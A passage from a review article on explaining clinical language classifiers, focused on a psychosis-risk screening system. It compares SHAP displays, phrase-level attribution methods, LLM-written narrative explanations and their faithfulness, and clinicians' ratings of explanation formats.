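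Averaging also penalises domains with many questions. The sample questions that Fong and colleagues print include 16 for unusual thoughts and experiences and three for unusual ideas about the body. If one answer were worth +0.48, all the others were worth zero, and each question took up about the same space in the rewritten text, the bar would be 0.16 in the domain with three questions and 0.03 in the domain with 16. A patient who believes that the television is talking to her, but answers no to every other question about unusual thoughts, would have a very short bar for that domain.

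This conflicts with how clinicians score the same interview. One of the two older interviews behind the PSYCHS combines several of the 15 symptoms into broader items, and Woods and colleagues specify that each broader item takes the highest score among its component symptoms. One severe symptom therefore gives the item a high score even if the others are absent. A clinician used to this rule may also mistake the bars for the patient's severity scores, since both use the same 15 labels, but the bars show how the classifier responded to a text.

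A missing bar can also mislead, because the transcript may end before the interview reaches that domain. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) used PSYCHS transcripts from the same international research programme that covered only the first 30 minutes of each interview. In that time, at-risk participants got through an average of 7.2 domains and healthy controls 13.0, presumably because people with symptoms have more to describe. The transcribed domains were enough to establish the at-risk label for only 45.8% of participants, although 77.7% had it. Fong and colleagues don't say whether their transcripts also stopped early. If they did, some plots would lack the symptom that led the interviewer to assign the label, and the classifier would have had to rely on other domains.

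### Adding token values and scoring a phrase whole

Both displays start from token values and combine them. An alternative is to treat a phrase or sentence as a single feature, hide all of it at once and calculate one value for it. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on attribution methods, describes this as switching a group of tokens on and off together. The result usually differs from the sum of the individual token values.

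In the invented example, the phrase "hearing voices" gets +1.8 from the partition tree that joins its two words first, but the words' separate SHAP values add up to only +1.4.

| How the analyst divides the text | "not" | "hearing voices" |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens, values added afterwards | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Two features, phrase hidden as a whole | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| "Not" always visible, phrase hidden as a whole | no value | +0.6 |

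The Shapley rule splits the negation's −2.4 equally among "not" and each of the symptom's tokens, so the symptom receives two-thirds of it when it is two tokens but only half when it is treated as one feature. If the tokenizer had broken the symptom into five fragments, all needed for the negation to have its effect, "not" would get −0.4 and the symptom's fragments would add up to +1.0. Medical terms often break into many fragments, so a chart built by adding token values can understate a denial just because the denied symptom has a long name.

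The third row instead shows how much the symptom adds when the denial is already in place. That may be the most useful number for a clinician, but it leaves out the contribution of "not". None of the rows is wrong, and the values in each add up to 0.6, so adding them does no harm as long as the sum covers the whole text. Problems arise when the boundary between two groups of tokens separates words that affect each other. This happens often between sentences in a clinical interview, for example when a patient describes a voice in one sentence and says in the next that it was a dream.

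### Methods that score phrases and sentences directly

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for language models that write summaries or answer questions about a document. The method treats sentences, phrases and words as features from the start. It first gives each sentence a value by removing sentences and measuring how much the model's output changes. It then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and calculates values for those. A program that analyses grammar identifies where the phrases begin and end.

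This greatly reduces computation, because the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of pieces. Since a summary is text, MExGen also needs a way to turn it into a number, such as the probability the model gives to its original summary. A risk classifier already produces a number, so a clinical version could skip this step.

The test removed the highest-ranked pieces, up to 20% of the document, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen did better than the SHAP library's partition method in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For one model answering questions about encyclopedia passages, MExGen scored 57.0 and the partition method 38.5, while for another model on the same passages the scores were 61.1 and 58.8. The partition method did better only for one model summarising news articles, where it scored 33.2 and MExGen 32.1.

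This is good evidence that scoring larger pieces need not make an explanation less faithful. It is weaker evidence that the larger pieces caused the improvement, because MExGen also has a different way of choosing which versions of the text to test. In one comparison, Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave a standard LIME program the same pieces and the same number of model runs, and their own variant of LIME still did clearly better, so some of the advantage must come from the calculation. But the simplest version of MExGen, which removes one piece at a time, came close to the best versions, so a crude method may work well enough if the pieces are well chosen.

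They also asked language models to rank the pieces of a document by importance to a summary the model had just written. On one set of news articles, DeepSeek-V3 scored 13.5, compared with 14.1 for the best version of MExGen. The smaller Granite-3.3 scored 7.1, compared with 17.4 for MExGen. DeepSeek-V3 did far better than GPT-4o's poor token scores on medical abstracts would suggest, perhaps because ranking numbered sentences and phrases is easier than scoring every token. No one has run MExGen on psychiatric interviews, and the 88 people in its user study were machine-learning practitioners at a technology company.

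In the kidney-stone study, Miok and colleagues argued that token values for hospital notes miss terms such as "chronic kidney disease". They called for methods that score phrases or medical entities, but did not test one. *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, comes closer to such a method. Like the earlier study, it uses LIME rather than SHAP on the same 467 notes, but it allows LIME to hide only the words in a selected list. One program fills the list with up to 512 key phrases per note, and another adds medical entities.

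In 20 notes of patients with long stays, removing the top-ranked words lowered the classifier's probability faster with the restricted method than with ordinary LIME (area under the curve 0.668 versus 0.742, where lower is better). The sample is small, but the direction makes sense because LIME no longer uses attempts on underscores and page formatting. The restriction only limits which words can have a value, and the paper describes the ranked items as words and tokens, so "chronic kidney disease" probably still gets three separate values.

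It also affects denials, because the key-phrase program skips words shorter than three characters. "No" will therefore normally have no value, although the classifier still receives it in every version of the note. This resembles the third row of the table above. The value for "blood" in "no blood in urine" would then reflect the denial, which is an improvement, but the chart would not show the clinician that "no" had mattered.

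### The patient's words and the rewritten text

In the system built by Fong and colleagues, the heatmap, the sentence extract and the domain plot all describe a paragraph written by Mistral-7B. The extract looks like a quotation from the interview, but Mistral-7B wrote it. The values in a domain's bar also belong to the model's words, which the patient may never have used.

The paper's examples show how much this can matter. The extracted sentence on guilt describes the patient's thoughts as ones that "significantly impact their daily life". In a transcript quotation printed with another example for the same symptom, apparently from the same interview, the patient says that "it affects little things in life". The patient may have used stronger words elsewhere. But PSYCHS interviewers consider interference with daily life when scoring a symptom, so the difference between "little things" and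 "significantly" could affect the score. SHAP would treat "significantly" as part of the patient's account even if the language model had supplied it.

Zhu and colleagues found errors of this type in a related task. A model about ten times the size of Mistral-7B wrote short reports on PSYCHS segments, and two experts checked a tenth of the reports. Most were accurate, but 2.7% contained an invented detail that affected the scoring, usually that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life when the participant had not said so. The model took this wording from scoring instructions in its prompt. Fong and colleagues' prompts contain no such instructions, so their error rate could be lower, but it could also be higher because their model is smaller. Fong and colleagues compared rewrites produced with three different prompts and found them similar in meaning, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is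 identical. This score measures agreement between the rewrites, not their accuracy, and all three could share the same mistake.

The simplest way to close this gap would be to leave out the rewriting. When Fong and colleagues divided transcripts into domains but did not rewrite them, BERT classified 91.8% of test interviews correctly, compared with 91.2% for the full system. MentalBERT scored 91.2% both ways. Rewriting therefore did not improve accuracy in these tests, though it did change the kinds of error. With BERT it produced fewer false alarms and more missed cases, and with MentalBERT it did the reverse. Rewriting also shortens the text, which reduces the computation the classifier needs and probably makes the extracts easier to read. Without it, however, the system could show clinicians the patient's own sentences.

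An analyst could also explain the whole process by hiding one of the patient's answers in the transcript, having Mistral-7B rewrite the segment, and measuring how the classifier's score changes. For a segment with 20 answers, removing each in turn would take 21 rewrites, including the original, which is feasible. Mistral-7B would have to produce the same paragraph from the same transcript every time. Otherwise, the analyst couldn't separate the effect of the missing answer from the effect of random changes in wording. A simpler safeguard would be to link every extracted sentence to the transcript passage it came from, so that the clinician could compare the two.

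### The segment score and the vote

A second gap is that SHAP explains the classifier's score for one segment, but the prediction the clinician sees comes from a vote among segments.

Suppose an interview has 15 segments. The classifier gives eight of them a 55% probability of risk and the other seven a 5% probability. The system flags the patient by a majority vote of eight to seven, although the average probability is only 32%. If the baseline is 50%, the eight corresponding domains have short bars of 5 percentage points pointing towards risk, and the other seven have long bars of 45 points pointing away from it. A clinician would see a plot that points strongly away from risk beneath a label that flags the patient, even though both are correct.

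Suppose we apply the Shapley rule to the vote itself, with the 15 domains as players and a hidden domain counted as a vote for "healthy". Nine domains vote "at risk", and the patient needs eight such votes to be flagged. The nine domains are interchangeable, so each gets one-ninth of the credit, and the other six get none. An exact explanation of the decision would therefore have nine bars of equal length. The bars in a symptom-domain plot differ in length because they reflect how sure the classifier was about each segment, which the vote discards.

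Averaging the segment probabilities instead of counting votes would make the plot consistent with the prediction. Shapley values are linear, so the values for an average of several scores are the averages of the values for each score. Each token's value for the interview would therefore be its value for its own segment divided by 15. If each bar showed the total for a domain, the bars would add up to the interview's score minus the baseline. Fong and colleagues did not test averaging, and it might reduce accuracy, though there is no obvious reason why it should.

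The vote also makes it harder to tell what a bar shows about the patient. Under the PSYCHS rules, a person with one marked symptom and none of the other fourteen can be at risk. If the classifier judged each segment only by the symptom it describes, the vote for that person would be 14 to 1 against risk. Yet the system finds 93% of at-risk interviews. Either most at-risk participants had symptoms in most domains, or the classifier has learned to recognise at-risk people from segments about symptoms they don't have, perhaps by how long or how hesitantly they answer. In the second case, the bar for jealous ideas could point towards risk even if the patient had none.

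Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by having language models score the severity and frequency of each symptom, as an interviewer would, and then applying a fixed rule based on the PSYCHS criteria. A chart of those scores would show the numbers that determined the outcome, on a scale clinicians already use. The best model's severity scores agreed fairly well with those of researchers (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). It found 93% of at-risk cases but correctly ruled out only 58% of the others. It worked from partial transcripts, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Fong and colleagues. In the cases where it was furthest off, its most common error was to treat ordinary experiences as symptoms, such as mistrust after being badly treated.

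## Do narrative summaries written by a language model explain the model or the patient?

A clinician can read a narrative summary like a colleague's note, without knowing how SHAP works. Whether the summary explains a prediction depends on what the language model was given. In the psychosis-risk system built by Fong and colleagues, SHAP selects a passage and a language model retells it without being given the SHAP values. Other systems give the language model the SHAP values to put into words. Zhu and colleagues did not use SHAP, and their language models read the interview, scored the symptoms and wrote a rationale. These methods could produce almost identical paragraphs about the same patient, but the paragraphs would not be equally good evidence of why the system flagged the patient.

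### Retelling a passage that SHAP selected

Fong and colleagues print the two prompts they gave to Qwen3-4B, the small language model that writes their narratives. In the first, they instruct it to act as an expert clinical interviewer and rewrite an excerpt as one "clinician-friendly paragraph" of at most three sentences about a named symptom. The excerpt is apparently the sentence with the highest average SHAP value and one sentence on either side. In the second, they request a quotation from the interviewee that "clearly illustrates" the symptom and supports an "anchor". They don't define the anchor, but it is presumably the sentence with the highest average SHAP value.

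Neither prompt includes a SHAP value, the classifier's prediction or any indication of which words raised the score. SHAP affects the narrative only through the choice of passage. The quotation is even less directly connected to the classifier, because it comes from the transcript, and the classifier's only input was a rewritten version.

The paper's example for ideas of guilt shows how much the retelling can add. The extracted sentence describes someone "constantly dwelling on past problems, which significantly impact their daily life". The narrative for the same symptom makes these statements:

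| Statement in the narrative | Does the extract support it? |
|---|---|
| Persistent, intrusive thoughts about moral concerns and other people's views | Only the persistence |
| Such thoughts occur particularly during emotional distress | No |
| Frequent rumination on past issues | Yes |
| Interference with daily functioning | Yes |
| Repeated episodes of intense, unexplained guilt | No |
| Guilt at least once a week | No |
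| Quotation: it "affects little things in life" | Partly, since the extract describes a significant effect |

The unsupported statements may come from the neighbouring sentences, which the paper does not print, and they may well be true of the patient. But they include the details a psychiatrist would care about most, the guilt and its weekly frequency. Guilt does not appear in the extract, and frequency matters because PSYCHS interviewers rate how often each symptom occurs. A clinician would assume that the weekly guilt contributed to the prediction. The procedure does not establish this, because the neighbouring sentences could have had near-zero or negative SHAP values.

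The prompts also presuppose that the symptom is present. If the selected sentence were "She says she has not been hearing voices", the second prompt would still require a quotation that clearly illustrates an auditory symptom, and it gives no option to answer that there is none. The model might quote the denial or, if it is less careful, pick another remark that sounds like a report of hearing voices.

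Giving a language model an explicit option not to answer seems to help. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten language models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated psychiatric interviews. Both groups could mark an item as "not assessable". Even for items that can be assessed from a transcript, the models did so 19.4% of the time and the clinicians 11.4%. The clinicians more often inferred symptoms that were not there. Fong and colleagues could add a similar option to their prompts with almost no effort.

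### Why agreement with the interview is not enough

Fong and colleagues checked the narratives with natural language inference, in which a program classifies a statement as following from a text, contradicting it or doing neither. The program classified 6.76% of the statements as contradicting their source. If each of a narrative's three sentences independently had a 6.76% chance of contradicting the source, about 19% of narratives would contain a contradiction. The true share could be lower if errors cluster in a few narratives, and the program also makes mistakes.

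The published figure also leaves out statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, it would leave out an invented "at least weekly" if the patient had never said how often the guilt occurred.

Even a narrative with no errors of either kind might not explain the classifier. For example, the auditory part of an interview might read: "She lives with her mother. She hears a voice calling her name. It happens about once a week." One classifier might respond to the voice, while another has learned from a quirk in its training data to respond to "lives with her mother". Both excerpts would include the sentence about the voice, because each includes the sentences next to the selected one. Instructed to describe an auditory symptom, Qwen3-4B would probably write much the same paragraph for both classifiers.

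Every statement in that paragraph would agree with the interview, and the faulty classifier would look as sensible as the good one. With the sentence extract alone, the clinician would have noticed a problem, since "She lives with her mother" is a strange reason to suspect psychosis. In this respect the narrative is worse than the extract it is built from. Printing the extract above the narrative would make the problem visible again.

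One could test the narrative's faithfulness directly by removing the details it mentions from the classifier's input and measuring how much the score changes. If the score stayed the same, the narrative would describe the patient but not the reason for the prediction. Fong and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Giving the language model the SHAP values

In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) gave their language model the information that Qwen3-4B lacks. Their classifier, developed on 42,464 visits to an American academic hospital, predicts whether a patient with a mental health condition will return to the emergency department within 30 days. Its inputs are mostly named features, such as heart rate, insurance type and the number of recent visits, rather than text tokens.

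For each patient, the language model receives the SHAP values in order of size, with their directions. It also receives averages for the patient group, the score ranges for low and high risk, and the patient's data. It can then write, for example, that a patient's four visits in two months is well above the average of 1.03 and contributed most to the high risk score. Anyone with the table of SHAP values can check that sentence.

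Two raters, a medical student and a graduate student in clinical informatics, checked 100 randomly chosen explanations in this way and found one error, a figure of 92 that should have been 93. The preprint, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance* (2025), describes the raters only as "experts". A student can compare a sentence with a table, but the raters also judged whether each explanation fitted established medical knowledge, which requires more experience.

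One error in 100 explanations is encouraging, but the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The paper reports 99 out of 100 on each of four criteria, including logical coherence. Because the error was a wrong digit, which is not a lapse of logic, the raters may have given each explanation one overall verdict instead of four separate ones.

A narrative that matches its SHAP values also reproduces the classifier's faults. This classifier identifies only 34% of the patients who return. It labels the others low-risk, and the narrative may fluently and accurately explain why the classifier gave that label. Some of the classifier's most influential features were categories such as "Unclear/Other" for exercise, which usually means nobody recorded the patient's habits. Ahmed and colleagues warn that these values probably reflect gaps in the records. A narrative that listed unclear exercise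 habits as a risk factor would be faithful to the classifier but would still mislead the doctor.

### Adding medical knowledge to the values

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, gave the language model much more material. Their system predicts in-hospital death among intensive-care patients with acute heart failure, using 18 clinical features and information from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that links related concepts. The language model receives the SHAP ranking, the patient's measurements, medical facts about each feature, related SNOMED concepts and the patient's notes. Ordinary code lists the features with their values and directions, so the language model doesn't have to work these out.

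The features named in the narratives made up 94.2% of the total absolute SHAP value. This figure excludes very small values and the numerical codes derived from SNOMED, which have no names that a narrative could mention. It also counts features that a narrative names but whose effect it misstates. On a stricter measure, which required the correct name, value and direction together, the narratives averaged 71.8%.

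Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report an overall "human-aligned" score of 0.807 for the narratives, compared with 0.558 for a text version of the SHAP values. A second language model, gpt-oss:20b, rated both kinds of text on four criteria, without any human raters. The overall score is the average across the four criteria.

| Criterion | SHAP values as text | Narrative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
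| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 | +0.008 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 | +0.145 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 | +0.321 |
| Sensemaking (helping a reader to organise the important facts) | 0.270 | 0.793 | +0.523 |
| **Overall** | **0.558** | **0.807** | **+0.249** |

Faithfulness accounts for less than 1% of the narrative's advantage. Almost all of the advantage comes from qualities that extra medical information would improve even if it were unrelated to the prediction. The 30 runs behind the averages also seem to concern a single hospital stay, so they measure how much the text varies when the model generates it again, not how well the method works for other patients.

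The example narrative goes beyond explaining the model's prediction and interprets the patient's condition. It describes high blood urea as a sign of cardiorenal syndrome, in which the heart and kidneys fail together, and low urine output as a sign of poor blood flow to the kidneys. It also recommends closer kidney monitoring. A SHAP value can show that urea raised the predicted risk, but not that the patient has cardiorenal syndrome, a diagnosis the classifier never made.

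The prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or attribution, so a reader of this paragraph can't tell which parts explain the prediction and which are medical opinion. Both may be useful to a doctor, but the explanation has to be checked against the table of SHAP values and the opinion by a cardiologist.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes added information that was not in its inputs. A smaller model they tried, gemma3:4b, sometimes reported that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when they were receiving neither. Qwen3-4B is about the same size, but its task of retelling three sentences is much easier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP output, not instead of it.

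### Do narratives keep the direction and rank?

*NEURON* relied partly on a language model's judgment of faithfulness, but *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a more objective test. One language model writes a narrative from a SHAP table, and another extracts the narrative's claims about each feature. A program then checks whether these claims match the table on each feature's value, direction and rank.

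A narrative can fail all three checks and still read well. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a narrative about a school student that gives the wrong value for how often the student goes out, reverses the effect of weekend drinking, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. A reader without the table would have no reason to suspect these errors.

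*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how often such errors happen. Its data covered credit, employment and education, so the results may not carry over exactly to medicine. Five language models wrote narratives for 100 people who had received an unfavourable decision in each of four datasets. Each model was given the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives the percentage of correct statements.

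| Language model | Feature value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

The best models are good enough for the method to work, and newer ones may do better. The smaller models matter too, because hospitals may prefer to run one on their own computers instead of sending psychiatric records to an outside company. Getting the direction wrong for a quarter of the most important features would be unacceptable in a clinic.

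Most of the direction errors also went the same way, with 86% presenting a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk that an employee would leave. GPT-4o mini presented it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that longer experience goes with stability. When all three top features pointed towards a student passing, some models produced summaries telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed past challenges.

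Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". An equivalent error in a psychosis screen would be to present evidence against risk as evidence for it. For example, a patient's remark that she hears voices only as she falls asleep might lower the risk score, but be listed in the narrative as another worrying detail. The clinician would then miss the best reason to question the flag, and the prediction would look better supported than it was.

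An explanation can also include information that the classifier never used. The prompts for the student data included each student's health, with a note that the classifier had not used it. For students in poor health, adding this information raised the share of GPT-4o mini's narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. In nearly half of its mentions of health, GPT-4o mini wrote that health affected the outcome. Systems like *NEURON* may have the same problem, because they supply the language model with clinical notes to make its explanations richer.

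Automatic checking can correct many of these errors before anyone reads the narrative. He and Martens send the language model a list of errors to fix, then check the revised text again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. Of the five versions of the system they tested, only the three without an extra component that asks for smoother prose improved faithfulness for every language model. Asking for better style may make a model's text less accurate.

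The "value" these tests check is the person's own data, such as a loan of 48 months, and not the size of the SHAP value. A narrative that called a feature with a SHAP value of 0.135 decisive and one with 0.134 minor would pass all three checks. The tests also don't cover SHAP values for tokens in clinical text, where the features are word fragments and often depend on one another.

### Does SHAP resist plain wording?

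In their cancer-risk study, Rago and colleagues wrote text explanations only for the leave-one-out method, which produces sentences such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". That figure is an actual change in predicted risk. A SHAP value is an average, so no equally simple sentence describes it. They argued that an accurate description would be too complicated for most readers, while a simplified one would misrepresent SHAP and make the comparison unfair.

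One reply is that a narrative doesn't have to explain the theory. "Difficulty swallowing raised the predicted risk more than anything else" gives a direction and a rank, and a program can check both. Readers of charts don't learn the theory either. When Rago and colleagues asked medical students and members of the public to pick the correct definition of the SHAP percentages from four options, both groups performed at about chance level. A narrative without the definition therefore lacks little that readers of charts were using.

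This reply works when features act more or less independently, but it fails for the invented text "not hearing voices". A narrative based on the SHAP values could correctly state that "voices" had the largest effect and that "hearing" raised the score slightly. Most readers would take this to mean that the score would be lower without "hearing". Removing "hearing" would instead raise the score from 0.6 to 1.2, and the word whose removal changes the score most is "not". The narrative would therefore be wrong about both direction and rank in the ordinary sense of the words, even though it reports the SHAP values correctly.

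Rago and colleagues therefore have a point, and it applies more strongly to clinical language than to their own list of risk factors. The most helpful sentence about this example would be "The denial lowered the score from 3 to 0.6", which requires only two runs of the classifier and no SHAP values. A practical system could use SHAP to find the passages that matter and leave-one-out tests to measure their effects. That would give the language model a few concrete facts to report instead of averages to interpret.

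### Assessing the interview without SHAP

Zhu and colleagues tested 11 open-weight language models, which a hospital can download and run itself. Llama-3.3-70B judged risk status correctly in 80.2% of 556 assessments, Qwen3-Next-80B in 79.3%, and the other nine models in 54% to 77%. The published rates imply that about 63% of the assessments were of people at risk, so a model that always answered "at risk" would have been correct about 63% of the time. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* also applied a language model to PSYCHS interviews, with a different rating scale, and found that the model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

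The written summaries are good accounts of the patient. Two experts read a tenth of the summaries written by Llama-3.3-70B and scored the symptoms from them alone. Their severity scores correlated at 0.86 with those of the researchers who had assessed the participants, so the summaries kept most of what matters for scoring. The experts judged that 93.3% of the summaries fully represented the transcript, and no summary left out a safety concern. Invented details that affected the scoring appeared in 2.7%, so the share with any invented detail is probably higher.

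It is less clear whether the summaries explain the model's scores. The same model chose the score and wrote the rationale, which is a closer link than Qwen3-4B has to the psychosis classifier. But a rationale can be plausible without describing what produced the score. The close agreement between the experts' scores and the model's (0.87) doesn't settle the question, because both could simply reflect the patient's symptoms.

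In about half of its 15 largest errors, the model treated an ordinary experience, such as mistrust after bullying, as a symptom. A clinician could catch this mistake if the summary mentioned the bullying. But the experts found that some summaries omitted clarifications that an experience was within the normal range. Such omissions would hide the model's most common serious error, although moderate omissions of this and other kinds affected only 0.8% of summaries.

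Extra material in the prompt also caused errors when Zhu and colleagues added example cases from an interview manual. This did not improve performance, and in some cases the models reported symptoms from the examples as if the participant had described them. The short prompts that Fong and colleagues use carry less of this risk because they contain little besides an excerpt and the name of a symptom.

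The removal test proposed for the psychosis narratives would also work here. If a rationale attributes a high suspiciousness score to one incident, an analyst could delete that incident from the transcript and run the model again. If the score stayed just as high, the incident was not necessary for it. The model might have relied on another passage, or the rationale might have had little to do with the score. Zhu and colleagues checked their summaries against the transcripts but did not run this test, so their evidence bears more on whether the summaries are accurate about the patient than on whether they are accurate about the model.

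## Which formats do clinicians prefer when they see several side by side?

In the psychosis study, clinicians rated displays made of sentences much higher than displays made of single words. Fong and colleagues had 28 clinical experts, including psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants, complete a ten-minute questionnaire about seven formats. These were the word bar plot, the token heatmap, the symptom-domain plot, the sentence extract, the narrative summary, a hybrid of the symptom-domain plot and a narrative, and a set of narratives about different symptoms.

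The experts scored how interpretable each option was, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable). Five raters also used a 7-point scale to rate how well a format matched the way they would understand symptom information and how clinically intuitive it was. The table gives the average scores.

| Format | Interpretability (28 raters, 1–5) | Clinical reasoning (5 raters, 1–7) | Clinical intuition (5 raters, 1–7) |
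|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level bar plot | 2.18 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Token heatmap | 2.50 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Symptom-domain plot | 3.71 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Sentence extract | 4.25 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Single narrative | 4.08 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Symptom-domain plot with narrative | 4.32 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

### What the statistics support

Fong and colleagues compared the formats in pairs. The four options containing sentences or narratives all scored significantly higher than both the word bar plot and the heatmap, and did not differ significantly from one another.

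The hybrid of chart and text had the highest average score, and the paper's abstract presents it as the experts' favourite, but it led the sentence extract by only 0.07 points. Across 28 people, that is two points in total, so the formats would have tied if two people had scored the hybrid one point lower. A hospital choosing between them should look at other differences, such as the details a language model may add to the narrative.

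The symptom-domain plot falls in between, with an average 1.21 points above the heatmap's, but Fong and colleagues report no significant advantage for it over either word display. With 28 raters, a gap of that size would normally be significant, so either opinions were sharply divided or the list of results is incomplete. The paper gives no standard deviations, so readers can't tell which.

The published test also appears to contain an error. Fong and colleagues checked whether the seven averages differed using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which allows for the same people scoring every format. They report F(6,28) = 26.485. The numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom, which depend only on the numbers of formats and raters. Seven formats and 28 raters should give 6 and 6 × 27 = 162. The printed 28 may be the number of raters, entered by mistake. It would also be correct for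 35 unrelated ratings, five per format, and five people answered the 7-point questions. The average of 28 whole-number scores can be 4.07 or 4.11, but not the 4.08 printed for the single narrative, so a couple of people may have skipped that item.

The main result probably holds despite these problems. An F value of 26 is highly significant with either 28 or 162 degrees of freedom. The 1.75-point gap between the sentence extract and the heatmap can also be checked without the published test. On a 5-point scale, a gap that large would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary paired t-test however much the 28 raters disagreed, though not necessarily after correcting for testing many pairs.

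The 7-point scores show the same pattern but add little evidence. With five raters, a one-point change in one person's score moves an average by 0.2. Even if all five had preferred one format to another, a simple sign test would not have reached significance (p = 0.06).

### What the raters asked for

Fong and colleagues also sorted 20 written comments by theme. Six favoured a chart combined with text. Four wanted something shorter, such as "dot points" instead of a paragraph, and three wanted a structured table of symptoms. Two asked for a clearer description of the patient's experience, and two wanted the model's inputs and outputs explained more clearly. The last three concerned an overview of several symptoms, a scale of risk severity, and access to the data.

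The six comments are better evidence for combining a chart with text than the hybrid's tiny lead in the scores is, because the commenters volunteered the idea. But one of them wanted a graph with "select sentences", a combination the questionnaire did not include.

Other clinicians have also asked for both combined formats and brevity. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. The model used measurements such as heart rate instead of text. Eighteen of the clinicians (46%) wanted to see several types together, and 30 (77%) preferred a short list of the most important features to a full one. These preferences conflict, since every extra display takes time to read.

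Grouping features also seems to help. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* reports that healthcare providers preferred displays that combined related features, such as all those based on blood pressure. This study also concerned measurements, but its finding may help explain why the symptom-domain plot scored 1.53 points more than the word plot. Both are bar charts of SHAP values, and the most obvious difference is that the symptom-domain plot groups the values under headings clinicians already use.

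Several suggestions were about the patient rather than the model. One expert asked for a table of all the symptoms with their "tenacity, distress, interference and frequency". This table would be useful, but a language model could fill it in from the interview without using the classifier. Another expert did not know whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. The classifier reads a rewritten summary of each segment, and anyone who thought otherwise would misjudge every format that shows or quotes its input.

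### How the questionnaire may have shaped the scores

The seven options differed in content as well as display. A word bar plot contains a handful of words, while the example narrative has several full sentences and a quotation from the patient. The questionnaire describes the extract option as sentences from "the most influential symptom categories". The plural suggests that this option may have covered more symptoms than the single narrative did. Experts may have preferred text because sentences are easier to read than bars, or because these sentences contained more information about the patient.

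The amount of text alone can't explain the scores, since a coloured transcript contains the most text. But the experts had little more than a minute for each option, far too little time to read a transcript. A heatmap of one well-chosen sentence might have scored as well as the same sentence in plain text.

The word displays came first in the questionnaire and the combined options near the end. Fong and colleagues do not mention shuffling the order, so the later formats may have looked better to the experts by comparison with the poor ones at the start. They also do not say whether any of the raters had helped design the new formats. The instructions for the symptom-domain plot described the healthy-control bars as green, but they are blue in the published figure. If the experts saw the blue version, the mismatch may have lowered their ratings of that plot.

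The introduction strongly favoured the system. It said the system was more than 90% accurate, called it "very exciting" and suggested that clinicians might not need to rate PSYCHS interviews in future. It also invited the experts to take part in the paper as clinical advisers. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please. Because the praise was for the system as a whole, it is more likely to have raised all the scores than to have changed their order, so the gaps between formats deserve more confidence than the scores themselves.

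The scores are also hard to interpret because none of the options was a prediction without an explanation. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) included that option. Participants rated written reports 3.70 on average for understandability, but they still gave a prediction with no explanation 3.24. Reports had a clearer lead on completeness, scoring 3.24 against 2.03 for heatmaps and 1.85 for no explanation. A heatmap on a medical image is very different from coloured words in a transcript, but participants in this study also preferred text.

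More seriously, nobody tested whether the experts understood the classifier. The experts were told to think about whether they understood the system's decision, which measures a feeling of understanding. They did not have to identify which symptom had moved the score most, or predict how the score would change if the patient had denied hearing voices. The two 7-point questions concerned symptom information and clinical intuition, so they come even closer to measuring plausibility alone. Fong and colleagues also did not measure trust or decisions, and the format people like best may not be the one that helps them decide well.

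The questionnaire therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the abstract. Experts in this field found sentence extracts and short narratives much easier to make sense of than word bar plots and transcript heatmaps, at least on a quick look. The scores do not show that narratives are better than extracts, that adding a chart helps, or that any format gave the experts a correct idea of how the classifier works.

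### Intensive-care notes

The closest comparison is a survey by Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, of 32 clinicians in the United States, 25 of them nurses and three of them doctors. The survey concerned a model that reads an intensive-care patient's admission note and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each of these explanations, in random order:

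- LIME highlights, with one colour for words that pointed towards death, another for words that pointed towards survival, and darker shades for stronger effects.
- Attention highlights, which marked the 30% of words with the largest attention weights in a single colour.
- The notes of three similar patients, with colours showing which medical terms matched.
- A free-text rationale, in which GPT-4 gave its top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

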